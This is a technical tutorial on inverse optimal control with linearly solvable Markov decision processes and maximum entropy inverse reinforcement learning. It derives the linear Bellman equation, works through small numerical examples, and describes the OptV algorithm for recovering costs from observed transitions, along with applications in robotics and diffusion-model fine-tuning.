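# Inverse optimal control with linearly solvable Markov decision processes and control as probabilistic inference

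## The problem of inferring costs from behaviour

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour the costs it acts to minimise. The agent, called the *demonstrator*, may be a driver, a foraging animal or a robot. Machine learning researchers call much the same problem inverse reinforcement learning, and speak of rewards rather than costs. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) point out in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists want the costs themselves, for instance to learn what the brain minimises when it moves an arm, while engineers often want only a controller that copies an expert.

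Two closely related approaches make it easier to infer costs from behaviour. One restricts attention to linearly solvable Markov decision processes (LMDPs), where recovering the costs becomes a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The other treats acting well as inference in a probabilistic model, so learning a reward becomes learning one probability in that model.

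### From costs to behaviour

A walker leaves a railway station and wants to get home. The *state* x is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the walker's location. An *action* a is something the walker can choose, such as trying the park gate or taking the road. *Transition probabilities* p(x'|x,a) give the chance of each next state x' after an action. For example, the gate might be open three days in four, with a long detour if it is locked. The *cost* ℓ(x,a) measures how bad it is to be in state x and take action a, here in minutes. The states, actions, transition probabilities and costs make up a Markov decision process (MDP), called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

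Leaving the station takes 2 minutes. Home is then 10 minutes away through the park, 30 by the detour and 18 by the road. The walker cannot choose well by looking only at the cost of the next step, and listing all possible futures soon becomes hopeless, since their number grows exponentially with time. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes the standard way out: a *value function* v(x), the total future cost to expect from state x under optimal control, which compresses everything relevant about the future into one number per state. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

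$$v(x) = \min_a \left\{ \ell(x,a) + E_{x' \sim p(\cdot|x,a)}[v(x')] \right\}$$

Trying the gate takes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 minutes on average, compared with 18 by the road. So v(station) = 2 + min(15, 18) = 17, and the optimal policy is to try the gate.

Going from costs to optimal behaviour is the *forward problem*. With a handful of states one works backwards from home. In larger problems v sits on both sides of the equation and inside a minimum, so the equation defines it only implicitly, and Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, call the general case computationally intractable for most control problems of practical interest. (In an LMDP the minimum has an explicit formula and the equation becomes linear, which is where the name comes from.)

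The walker's problem ends at the front door. Other problems run for a fixed number of steps, or forever, in which case a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 often multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, at each step.

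### From behaviour to costs

In the *inverse problem*, an observer knows the map and the odds that the gate is open, but not the costs the walker assigns to each route. The observer watches the walker try the gate every morning and tries to work out what this implies about those costs.

If the walker is simply optimal, we can infer very little about the costs from the route. Given the figures for the park, the road must cost at least 15, but 16 fits the observations as well as 60. Doubling every cost fits equally well. So does setting every cost to zero, since every route is then optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this all-zeros case as their example of why the problem is ill-posed. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish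 differences such as overall scale, which never change the optimal policy, from differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. The second kind matters to anyone who wants to reuse the costs. If the walker never goes north of the station, the data don't determine the costs there, and a robot that starts there with the wrong costs can take the wrong route.

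Assumptions about the form of the cost can remove the ambiguity. Nakano (2026), in *Inverse Stochastic Control via Generalized Schrödinger Problems*, scores a candidate cost by its *suboptimality gap*, which is the cost of the observed behaviour under that candidate minus the lowest cost any behaviour could achieve. In Nakano's worked example, a controller steers a noisy point on a line at a cost of 10x² + θu² per unit of time, where x is the position, u the steering effort and θ an unknown weight. With data from a controller that is optimal for θ = 1, the gap is zero only at θ = 1. This result depends largely on the fixed coefficient of 10, which sets the scale and excludes the all-zeros cost, whose gap is zero for any behaviour. The later section on uniqueness discusses how far an LMDP can do without such assumptions.

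The other difficulty is computational. Most inverse methods start from a guessed cost, solve the forward problem for it, compare the result with the data, adjust the guess and repeat, so one inverse problem requires solving many forward ones. Dvijotham and Todorov think this defeats the purpose, because people often turn to demonstrations when they cannot solve the forward problem. In their example, walking, a sensible cost is easy to write down (keep the body's centre of mass off the ground, move towards the goal at some speed, save energy), but in 2010 nobody could compute a feedback controller that minimised it for a realistic body. By their account, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, working on aerobatic helicopters, tried their own method for learning from an expert, gave it up, and instead recorded reference trajectories flown by human radio pilots. The 2010 paper offers the first inverse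 method that never solves the forward problem. It estimates the value function from the data and then computes the cost by a formula.

### Choice with mistakes

Suppose the walker now takes the road on one morning in twenty and the gate on the rest. An agent who minimises cost exactly never takes the more costly route, so the road must cost exactly 15, the same as the gate. How much more often the walker takes the gate has no effect on this inference. Ziebart and colleagues note that such problems are common, either because the demonstrator makes mistakes or because the model omits something the demonstrator responds to.

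The remedy is a model in which better options are more probable but worse ones remain possible. The usual choice is the *softmax* rule. If c(a) is the expected total cost after action a, then

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(-c(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-c(a')/\alpha)}$$

where α, the *temperature*, sets how noisy the choices are. The road costs 3 minutes more than the gate. At α = 1 the rule sends the walker down the road 4.7% of the time, at α = 3 it is 27%, and at α = 0.5 about one morning in 400.

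The rule can be used in reverse to infer costs from frequencies. At α = 1, odds of 19 to 1 imply a cost difference of log 19, or 2.94 minutes. The walker's mistakes, which made the inference fail under exact optimality, now show how much worse the road is. A walker who never took the road would be less informative, since the best-fitting difference would be infinite. However, the data determine only the difference divided by α, so the scale has to be set separately.

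The rule can apply to single actions or to whole routes, and the two versions can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A softmax over actions, with each action scored by the best route that follows it, gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and the split changes for the trip back. A softmax over whole routes gives each route a third in both directions. They chose the softmax over whole routes so that a route's probability falls exponentially as its total cost rises and equally good routes are equally likely.

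Why an exponential, and not some other decreasing function? One answer uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin 0.69, and the walker's 95–5 split 0.20. The softmax rule is the policy that minimises expected cost minus α times entropy. At α = 1, this quantity is 15 for always trying the gate, 16.5 − 0.69 = 15.81 for tossing a fair coin between the routes, and 14.95 for the softmax policy, the lowest possible value. The softmax value equals −log(e^−15 + e^−18), a *soft minimum* of 15 and 18. Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter shows that the soft minimum approaches the ordinary minimum as the costs are scaled up.

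Ziebart and colleagues also derive the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, they choose the one that makes no further assumptions. Gleave and Toyer explain that this is useful in practice because the model gives every set of demonstrations some probability, even if no interesting reward makes all of them optimal. However, the model assumes that errors are random and become rarer as their cost increases. A walker who misses the park because they don't know it exists makes a different kind of error, and the method would wrongly infer that they dislike parks.

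The other tool is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution u departs from another, p:

$$KL(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_i u_i \log \frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence of u from p is zero when the two distributions are equal and infinite if u allows something that p rules out. If a walker with no preference would split evenly between gate and road, a walker who splits 95–5 diverges from that by 0.49 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.83 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

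Todorov uses KL divergence as the cost of control. In his simplest example, a fair coin costs 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent may bias the coin, but this adds a cost equal to the KL divergence between the biased coin and the fair one. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average, while forcing tails every time costs log 2, or 0.69. The best bias makes heads come up 27% of the time, for a total expected cost of 0.38. The walker at α = 3 gave the same 27% because in both cases the difference in cost divided by the temperature is 1. The KL cost therefore also leads to softmax choice, but relative to a default distribution p. When p is uniform over n options, the KL divergence is log n minus the entropy, so the two formulations are equivalent.

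### Where the methods came from

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy, and found methods for some simple cases. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether every feedback law that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost. Not every law is. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), which credits Kalman with inventing the field, the laws that qualify are those whose gain matrix equals the transposed input matrix times the Lyapunov matrix. The gain matrix turns the state into a control signal, and the Lyapunov matrix describes an energy-like quantity that falls as the stabilised system runs. None of this work used data. Inverse reinforcement learning later took observed behaviour as its starting point, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and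 Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

The linear equations have a separate history. Levine traces the link between control and inference to Kalman again, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating hidden states also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 1982 Wendell Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter applied a logarithmic transformation to a control problem that corresponds to non-linear filtering, which made its continuous-time Bellman equation linear. Dvijotham and Todorov describe such results as a mathematical curiosity that nobody used to solve control problems for decades. That changed in 2005, when Hilbert Kappen showed that the solution is also a path integral, an average over random trajectories, which a computer can estimate by sampling. Todorov,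 working independently, asked whether the transformation would work with arbitrary dynamics, and introduced LMDPs in 2006.

Ziebart and colleagues published their maximum entropy method in 2008 and applied it to taxi drivers' routes. In 2010, Dvijotham and Todorov developed methods for inferring costs in LMDPs and found that the 2008 method solves the inverse problem for a special case of the LMDP. Levine's 2018 tutorial described this work and much of reinforcement learning with one graphical model. Nakano's current survey of the field lists three main strategies: matching the demonstrator's behaviour or maximising its likelihood, checking how badly a candidate cost violates the conditions for optimality, and minimising the suboptimality gap. The LMDP methods use the first strategy, by maximising likelihood.

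### Notation

The two approaches use opposite sign conventions. It is simplest to keep both, with costs q for LMDPs and rewards r = −q for the graphical model.

| | LMDP | Graphical model |
|---|---|---|
| State | x | s |
| What the agent chooses | next-state probabilities u(x'\|x) | action probabilities π(a\|s) |
| Payoff at each step | state cost q(x), plus a KL control cost | reward r(s,a) |
| Total over the future | v(x), lower is better | V(s), higher is better |

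The letter α stands for the temperature and γ for the discount factor throughout, although Todorov's papers write the discount factor as α.

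## Setting up a control problem with a linear Bellman equation

The smallest LMDP is the coin toss described above, which has one decision and no future. If heads, which costs 1, comes up with probability h, the expected total cost is

$$h + h\log\frac{h}{0.5} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{0.5}$$

Its derivative is 1 + log(h/(1 − h)), which is zero at h = 1/(1 + e), the 27% given earlier. The total cost is 0.38, of which 0.27 comes from heads and 0.11 from the bias.

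*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) describes this control cost as a price. Before each transition, the agent sets a price of log(u/p) on every possible next state. It pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative, so the KL divergence is its expected payment. In the coin toss, the agent pays 0.38 for tails and collects 0.62 for heads. Heads also costs 1, so the total is 0.38 either way. In every LMDP, the total under the optimal policy is the same for every outcome, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving some probability towards an outcome with a smaller total.

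### Deriving the linear equation

In an ordinary MDP, the agent picks an action from a list, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. In an LMDP, the agent picks the next-state probabilities u(x'|x) directly. Todorov justifies this by arguing that an action such as "go left" only has meaning through the transition probabilities it produces. The agent can vary these probabilities continuously, so calculus can replace a search through a list of actions.

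The agent's freedom has a limit and a price. The limit comes from the *passive dynamics* p(x'|x), which describe how the state would move if the agent did nothing. The agent cannot give any probability to a transition that p rules out, so it cannot jump straight to the goal. (What "doing nothing" means for a person is a harder question, which a later section takes up.) The price enters through the cost of each step:

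$$\ell(x,u) = q(x) + KL(u(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x))$$

The state cost q(x) can be any function. With this cost, the Bellman equation becomes

$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u E_{x' \sim u(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)} + v(x')\right]$$

Now define the *desirability function* z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where little future cost is expected. Since v(x') = −log z(x'), the expression in brackets is the logarithm of u(x'|x) divided by p(x'|x)z(x'). Its expectation would be a KL divergence between u and the product pz, except that pz does not add up to 1. It adds up to

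$$G[z](x) = \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\,z(x')$$

which is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing pz by G[z](x) turns it into a proper probability distribution, and the division leaves behind a term −log G[z](x) that does not depend on u:

$$v(x) = q(x) - \log G[z](x) + \min_u KL\left(u(\cdot|x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot|x)\,z(\cdot)}{G[z](x)}\right)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the optimal choice is

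$$u^*(x'|x) = \frac{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}{G[z](x)}$$

The last term is then zero, which leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x). Exponentiating both sides gives

$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\,G[z](x)$$

G[z] is a weighted average of values of z, so this equation is linear in z. It no longer contains a minimisation, so solving it doesn't require a search over actions.

The formula for u* multiplies the passive probability p(x'|x), which does not depend on any costs, by the desirability z(x'), which does not depend on the agent's current state. Given the passive dynamics, one number per state is therefore enough to determine optimal behaviour everywhere, and the inverse method in the next section relies on this.

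### Solving a three-state example

Take three states, A, B and the goal G. A and B cost 1 per visit and G costs 0 and ends the task. Under the passive dynamics, the state moves from A to A or B with equal chance, and from B to A or G with equal chance. At the goal v = 0, so z(G) = 1. The linear equation gives one line for each of the other states:

$$z(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}\,(z(A) + z(B)), \qquad z(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}\,(z(A) + 1)$$

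The solution is z(A) = 0.043 and z(B) = 0.192. Taking −log gives expected total costs of 3.14 from A and 1.65 from B. The formula for u* gives the optimal probabilities, which are 0.192/(0.043 + 0.192) = 0.82 for moving from A to B and 1/(0.043 + 1) = 0.96 for moving from B to G.

An agent that never intervenes has no control cost but takes six steps on average to get from A to G, for a total cost of 6. An agent that forces the shortest route incurs a cost of 2 for the two states and log 2 for each of the two moves, for a total of 3.39. The optimal agent takes 2.32 steps on average and has a control cost of 0.82, for a total of 3.14. It accepts some delay because making every move certain would add more control cost than it would save in state cost.

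For larger problems, put the desirabilities of the non-terminal states in a vector z_N. Let P_NN hold the passive probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, and P_NT those of moving from non-terminal to terminal ones. Then

$$\left(\mathrm{diag}(\exp(q_N)) - P_{NN}\right) z_N = P_{NT}\exp(-q_T)$$

where q_N and q_T are the state costs of the two groups. In the example this reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} e - 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & e \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z(A) \\ z(B) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

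A standard linear solver only has to solve this system once. Policy iteration, a common method for ordinary MDPs, solves a system of the same size to evaluate each policy, then improves the policy and repeats. By Todorov's count, solving an LMDP takes as much computation as half a step of policy iteration.

One can also start with every z equal to 1 and apply the linear equation repeatedly, which Todorov calls Z iteration. In the example, five rounds give 0.046 and 0.193, and each further round removes about 70% of the remaining error. Todorov's 2006 paper proves that the error always shrinks exponentially. It shrinks faster when state costs are large, and in simulations on random problems the number of rounds did not grow systematically with the number of states.

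In the matrix form, the terminal costs appear only on the right-hand side, so it is enough to solve the system once for each exit. The solution for any new set of exit costs is then the sum of these solutions, each weighted by exp(−cost of that exit). Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, store the solutions in a matrix with one row per non-terminal state and one column per exit, and prove that an agent can learn this matrix from experience. In the three-state example, the matrix is a single column with entries 0.043 and 0.192. If reaching G cost 2 instead of nothing, the solution would be this column divided by e², and both expected costs would rise by 2.

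### Average cost and discounting

Some tasks never end, and then the total cost is infinite. The agent minimises the average cost per step, c, and v(x) measures how much more it costs to start in x than elsewhere. Todorov shows that the equation becomes

$$\exp(-c)\,z = QPz$$

where Q is a diagonal matrix with the values exp(−q(x)) on its diagonal and P holds the passive probabilities. A vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The solution here is the eigenvector of QP with the largest eigenvalue, and c is minus the logarithm of that eigenvalue.

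The coin toss repeated forever makes a good check. There are two states, heads and tails, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin:

$$QP = \begin{pmatrix} 0.184 & 0.184 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 0.684, so c = −log 0.684 = 0.38 per toss, as before. In the eigenvector, the desirability of heads is 0.368 times that of tails, so heads again comes up 27% of the time. Eigenvectors can be rescaled, so here z is determined only up to a constant factor and v only up to an added constant. Problems with a fixed number of steps are also linear, because z at each step is a linear function of z at the next.

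Discounting breaks the linearity. If the agent multiplies future costs by γ, the term v(x') in the Bellman equation becomes γv(x'), and exponentiating it gives a power of z:

$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\,z(x')^{\gamma}$$

In discounted problems, the minimisation still has a closed form, with z^γ replacing z in the formula for u*. But a linear solver no longer works, and solutions for different exits can no longer be added together. Todorov reports that applying the equation repeatedly still converges quickly in practice. Dvijotham and Todorov do not cover discounted problems in their 2012 chapter.

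Treating 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at each step gives a linear equation, but for a different agent. If stopping has no cost, the equation is z(x) = exp(−q(x))(γG[z](x) + 1 − γ). In an LMDP, the agent can change the chance of stopping, like any other transition probability, by incurring a control cost. When every state has a positive cost, the agent will incur a control cost to stop early.

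### The probability of a whole path

Combining the formula for u* with the linear equation gives another way to write the optimal probabilities:

$$u^*(x'|x) = \exp(-q(x))\,p(x'|x)\,\frac{z(x')}{z(x)}$$

Multiply these along a path x_0, x_1, …, x_T that ends at a goal. Each z in the middle appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel. At the end, z(x_T) = exp(−q(x_T)), which leaves

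$$P^*(x_1,\ldots,x_T\,|\,x_0) = \frac{1}{z(x_0)}\exp\left(-\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(x_t)\right)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}|x_t)$$

The probability of a path under optimal control is its passive probability, times exp(−total state cost), divided by z at the start. For example, the path A, B, G has passive probability 1/4 and costs 2, so its optimal probability is (0.25 × e^−2)/0.043 = 0.78. Up to rounding, this equals 0.82 × 0.96, the product of the optimal probabilities of its two steps. The path that first waits a step in A has passive probability 1/8 and costs 3, so its optimal probability is 0.14.

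If two paths are equally likely under the passive dynamics and have the same total cost, they are also equally likely under optimal control. For example, the paths A→A→A→B→G and A→B→A→B→G each have probability 0.026. This is very close to Ziebart and colleagues' softmax over whole routes. Todorov also notes that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and exp(−q) as the likelihood. The section on control as inference develops this idea.

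The probabilities of all paths from x_0 must add up to 1, so z(x_0) must equal the sum of everything else in the formula:

$$z(x_0) = E_{p}\left[\exp\left(-\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(x_t)\right)\right]$$

This is the *path-integral* form, in which the expectation is over paths drawn from the passive dynamics. In the example, we can estimate z(A) by simulating many uncontrolled walks from A and averaging exp(−number of steps). The estimate tends to 0.043, which corresponds to the optimal cost of 3.14, even though the uncontrolled walks take six steps on average.

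A few short, low-cost walks supply most of this average, so if uncontrolled walks rarely reach the goal, the estimate needs a huge number of them. Importance sampling helps by drawing paths from a better-controlled process and multiplying each path's contribution by its passive probability over its probability under that process. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that the ideal process to sample from would be the optimal one. By the trajectory formula, every path would then give exactly z(x_0). The optimal process isn't known in advance, so in practice the current best guess takes its place.

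An agent can also learn z one transition at a time. After moving from x to x' under the passive dynamics, it moves its estimate of z(x) towards exp(−q(x))z(x'). Todorov calls this Z-learning and compared it with Q-learning, the standard method that stores a value for every pair of state and action. For a fair comparison, Todorov built pairs of grid-world problems with the same optimal costs, one linearly solvable and one conventional. In the 2006 tests the two methods were equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. If the agent explores with other dynamics, Z-learning needs to know p to correct for the difference.

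### What the linear form excludes

The agent in an LMDP can change any transition probability, including those of events that a real agent cannot influence. For example, the park gate is open with probability 0.75, and trying it takes the walker 10 minutes if it is open and 30 if it is locked, so 15 on average. But if "gate open" and "gate locked" are next states with passive probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the linear equation gives −log(0.75e^−10 + 0.25e^−30) ≈ 10.29 instead of 15, because the agent in the model can make sure that the gate is open for a KL penalty of 0.29.

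A model avoids this if it puts the control cost on the agent's choice of action and then draws the next state at random, but its Bellman equation is no longer linear. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026), that equation has the expected future cost inside the exponential. For the gate, this gives exp(−15) instead of the average of exp(−10) and exp(−30). The two forms agree when each action leads to one definite next state, because choosing an action is then the same as choosing a state. Suh and Tanaka (2025), in *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, therefore assume deterministic transitions, and call both that assumption and the absence of discounting critical. Esterhuysen and Jonsson state the more general condition that some real policy must be able to produce each distribution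 the formula for u* could give.

Todorov's 2009 paper also approximates ordinary MDPs with LMDPs. For each state, it solves a linear system in q and log p so that every original action, treated as a choice of u, keeps its original cost. The agent then takes the original action closest to the LMDP's solution. Todorov tested this on a machine repair problem with 100 levels of wear, 50 time steps and ten levels of repair spending. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, while a random policy cost 64% more. Todorov had no general bounds on the error.

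The other restriction is that the KL divergence enters the cost with a fixed weight, so shifting the dynamics by a given amount has a higher control cost when the passive dynamics are less noisy. The section on reward scale covers this link between noise and control cost.

### Continuous time

The same construction works for a system that moves continuously, such as a car or an arm. Its state follows

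$$dx = a(x)\,dt + B(x)(u\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega)$$

where a(x) is the motion without control, u is now a vector of control signals, B(x) turns controls into motion, and ω is random jitter of size σ. Over a short time h, the passive dynamics are a normal distribution, and the control moves its mean without changing its spread. As Zhong and Todorov, in *Aggregation Methods for Lineary-solvable Markov Decision Process*, work out, the KL divergence between the two distributions is h‖u‖²/2σ², so the control cost of an LMDP becomes the quadratic energy cost that engineers already use. In the limit of small h the linear equation becomes q(x)z(x) = L[z](x), where L[z] is the expected rate of change of z when nobody controls the system. The best control pushes in the direction in which log z rises fastest, as far as B allows. The noise must act only where the controls can act, and Todorov considers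 this a more serious limitation than the KL cost, because it excludes disturbances that the controls cannot produce. The discrete-time version does have an advantage with collisions. Zhong and Todorov modelled a car that stops dead when it hits a wall, which the continuous equation cannot represent.

### Speed on forward problems

Todorov tested the forward method in 2009 on a map of internet routers as of 2003, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 connections. The task was to find the length of the shortest path from every node to a chosen destination. The passive dynamics were a random walk along the connections, and every node except the destination had the same cost ρ. When ρ is large, the state costs are much larger than the control costs, and v(x)/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. In the three-state example, the true length from A is 2, and v(A)/ρ is 3.14 at ρ = 1 and 2.03 at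 ρ = 40. Rounding v(x)/ρ down gives the exact length as long as the control cost of forcing the shortest path is less than ρ.

With ρ = 40, rounding down gave the right length for every node on the map. The calculation was about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the problem, with both programs equally optimised. Todorov then solved 500 versions with random destinations at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70. Low values left some lengths wrong, and high values made some entries of z too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, but a comfortable range of values in between worked. Todorov did not time the method against dedicated shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's. The speedup is evidence that a linear equation is easier to solve than an ordinary Bellman equation, but it is little evidence about the best way to find a shortest path.

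The other test was a car that has to cross a valley and park on the far side at low speed, using little time and energy. Todorov divided position and velocity into a 101-by-101 grid and solved the LMDP version with Z iteration. For comparison, he ran policy iteration and value iteration, which applies the ordinary Bellman equation repeatedly, on a version with 101 possible accelerations. All three methods produced controllers that performed equally well, but Z iteration needed about 10 times fewer updates than policy iteration and 100 times fewer than value iteration.

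An update here means one multiplication of a matrix by a vector. The count understates the gain because it leaves out the search over 101 accelerations, which only the baselines had to do. Todorov also tuned policy iteration by hand, stopping each evaluation after 20 rounds. The state had only two dimensions, though, and a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhong and Todorov replaced the grid with overlapping clusters placed where the controlled system spends its time. They controlled up to seven masses on springs, a problem with 14 dimensions, using 399 clusters. On a two-link arm that had to swing upright, however, their approximation tended to smooth out the value function, and the controls were often too weak.

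### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Robotics uses the path-integral form most directly. In *model predictive path integral control*, a robot simulates many random variations on its current plan, weights each by exp(−cost/temperature), moves the plan to the weighted average, carries out the first step and repeats. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this on a real seven-joint arm in *Real-Time Dynamics-Based Torque-Sampling MPPI for Compliant and Force Aware Manipulation*. The controller simulated 128 sequences of joint torques 0.18 seconds ahead and updated its plan 166 times a second. The arm held its position to within 1.4 centimetres on average while pressing in another direction with a set force, and yielded when someone pushed it. Homburger, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) note in *Gauss-Newton accelerated MPPI Control* that engineers mostly use the method as a random search on deterministic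 problems, and that its performance can fall in high dimensions. Here the noise is a search tool, so the weights need not match any real passive dynamics.

In *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning*, Shaffer, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict the coefficients of a continuous, linear desirability equation from the shape of a map. These coefficients include the running cost at each point. An ordinary linear solver then finds z for the whole map. Because z solves this equation, a robot that follows it cannot run into a wall or settle in a false minimum, whatever the network predicts. On maps unlike those in training, the planner did up to five times better than networks that predict the value function directly.

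Suh and Tanaka wanted a linear Bellman equation so that they could run reinforcement learning on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption lets a cloud computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but comparing two encrypted numbers is hard. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares actions at every step to find the minimum, while the linear equation needs only additions and multiplications. They tested Z-learning on encrypted data in a small grid world, where it converged with an acceptable error.

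Image generation has become another large application. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small random steps. Developers often want to adjust a trained model so that its images score higher on some reward r while staying close to what it learned. This is a continuous LMDP in which the trained model provides the passive dynamics and the cost is −r at the final step. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) uses this formulation. The target is the original distribution of images multiplied by exp(βr), where β sets the strength of the reward. In *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained model's steps with a simpler linear process and corrected the final cost to compensate. They prove that the optimum is the same, and their version trained up to four times faster with similar or better scores.

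Because the trajectory formula divides by z(x_0), the controlled distribution of images depends on the starting noise, which can bias the result away from the target. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) describes this bias as largest when the starting noise largely determines the image. *Adjoint Matching* removes the bias by adding enough randomness during training that the final image is independent of the starting noise. Then z(x_0) is the same for every start and only normalises the distribution. Some methods drop the KL cost and maximise only the reward, which *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies as the zero-temperature limit. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) avoids the gradient of the reward by using Kappen's path integral to estimate the control from the rewards of uncontrolled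 samples.

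## Recovering the value function first and the cost second

In terms of the value function v, the demonstrator's optimal next-state probabilities in an LMDP are

$$u^*(x'|x) = \frac{p(x'|x)\exp(-v(x'))}{\sum_{y} p(y|x)\exp(-v(y))}$$

Observed transitions are therefore direct evidence about v. Once we have v, the linear Bellman equation gives q without any further search. Dvijotham and Todorov built their OptV algorithm on this. It assumes that we know p, and it has four steps:

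1. Collect transitions (x, x') made by the demonstrator. They need not form whole trajectories, and they can start anywhere.
2. For each state, count the arrivals a(x') and the departures b(x).
3. Find the v that minimises

$$L(v) = \sum_{x'} a(x')\,v(x') + \sum_x b(x)\log\sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\exp(-v(x'))$$

4. Compute the cost from

$$q(x) = v(x) + \log\sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\exp(-v(x'))$$

Step 3 is maximum likelihood. For one transition, −log u* equals v(x') plus the logarithm of the sum, minus log p(x'|x). The last term does not depend on v, so it can be dropped. Adding the remaining terms over all transitions gives L.

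The derivative of L with respect to v(y) is the observed number of arrivals at y minus the number that the current v predicts, given the departures. At the minimum, the two numbers are equal in every state. L depends only on the counts of departures and arrivals, not on which departure led to which arrival. Adding a constant to v leaves L unchanged, because there are as many arrivals as departures. In a problem with a goal, the known cost of the goal fixes the constant.

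### Why the search is easy

L is convex in v. The first sum is linear, and each logarithm in the second sum is convex because its second derivative in any direction d is the variance of d(x') under the predicted next-state probabilities, which is never negative. L need not be convex in z = exp(−v), because each term of the second sum becomes b(x) log Σ p(x'|x)z(x'), which is concave. Suppose that out of 1,000 departures from B in the three-state example, 41 go back to A and 959 go to the goal. The part of L from these departures is convex in v(A) everywhere, but as a function of z(A) it is convex below z(A) = 0.25 and concave above it.

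Dvijotham and Todorov tried minimising over z and found it slower and prone to local minima. With one free positive z per state, changing variables from the value function to z cannot create new local minima, because the mapping is continuous and invertible. The trouble probably came from the flat regions at large z, where an optimiser can stall, or from approximating z with features.

The objective is convex, so Newton's method is a natural choice, and OptV uses it with exact first and second derivatives. Todorov noticed in 2009 that the matrix of second derivatives tends to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the combined size of the other entries in its row, and suggested a method that needs less computation because it keeps only the diagonal. In fact, each diagonal entry exactly equals that combined size, because adding a constant to v doesn't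 change the objective.

Evaluating L takes one multiplication of the matrix of passive probabilities by a vector. The search can try any v, because every v is optimal for the cost that step 4 assigns to it. A search over q, by contrast, must solve the linear system for z for each candidate q before computing the likelihood.

### Inverting the three-state example

The states A, B and G have true costs of 1, 1 and 0, as before. An observer who doesn't know the costs of A and B records 1,000 transitions from each. From A, 816 go to B and 184 stay in A. From B, 959 reach G and 41 go back to A.

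The observer starts with v = 0 everywhere, which predicts passive behaviour: 1,000 arrivals at A and 500 each at B and G. The observed numbers are 225, 816 and 959, so v(A) has to rise. With v(G) held at 0, four Newton steps give v(A) = 3.15 and v(B) = 1.66. Step 4 then gives the costs:

| State | Arrivals | Departures | Estimated v | True v | Estimated q | True q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 225 | 1,000 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 1.00 | 1 |
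| B | 816 | 1,000 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 1.01 | 1 |
| G | 959 | 0 | 0 (fixed) | 0 | – | 0 |

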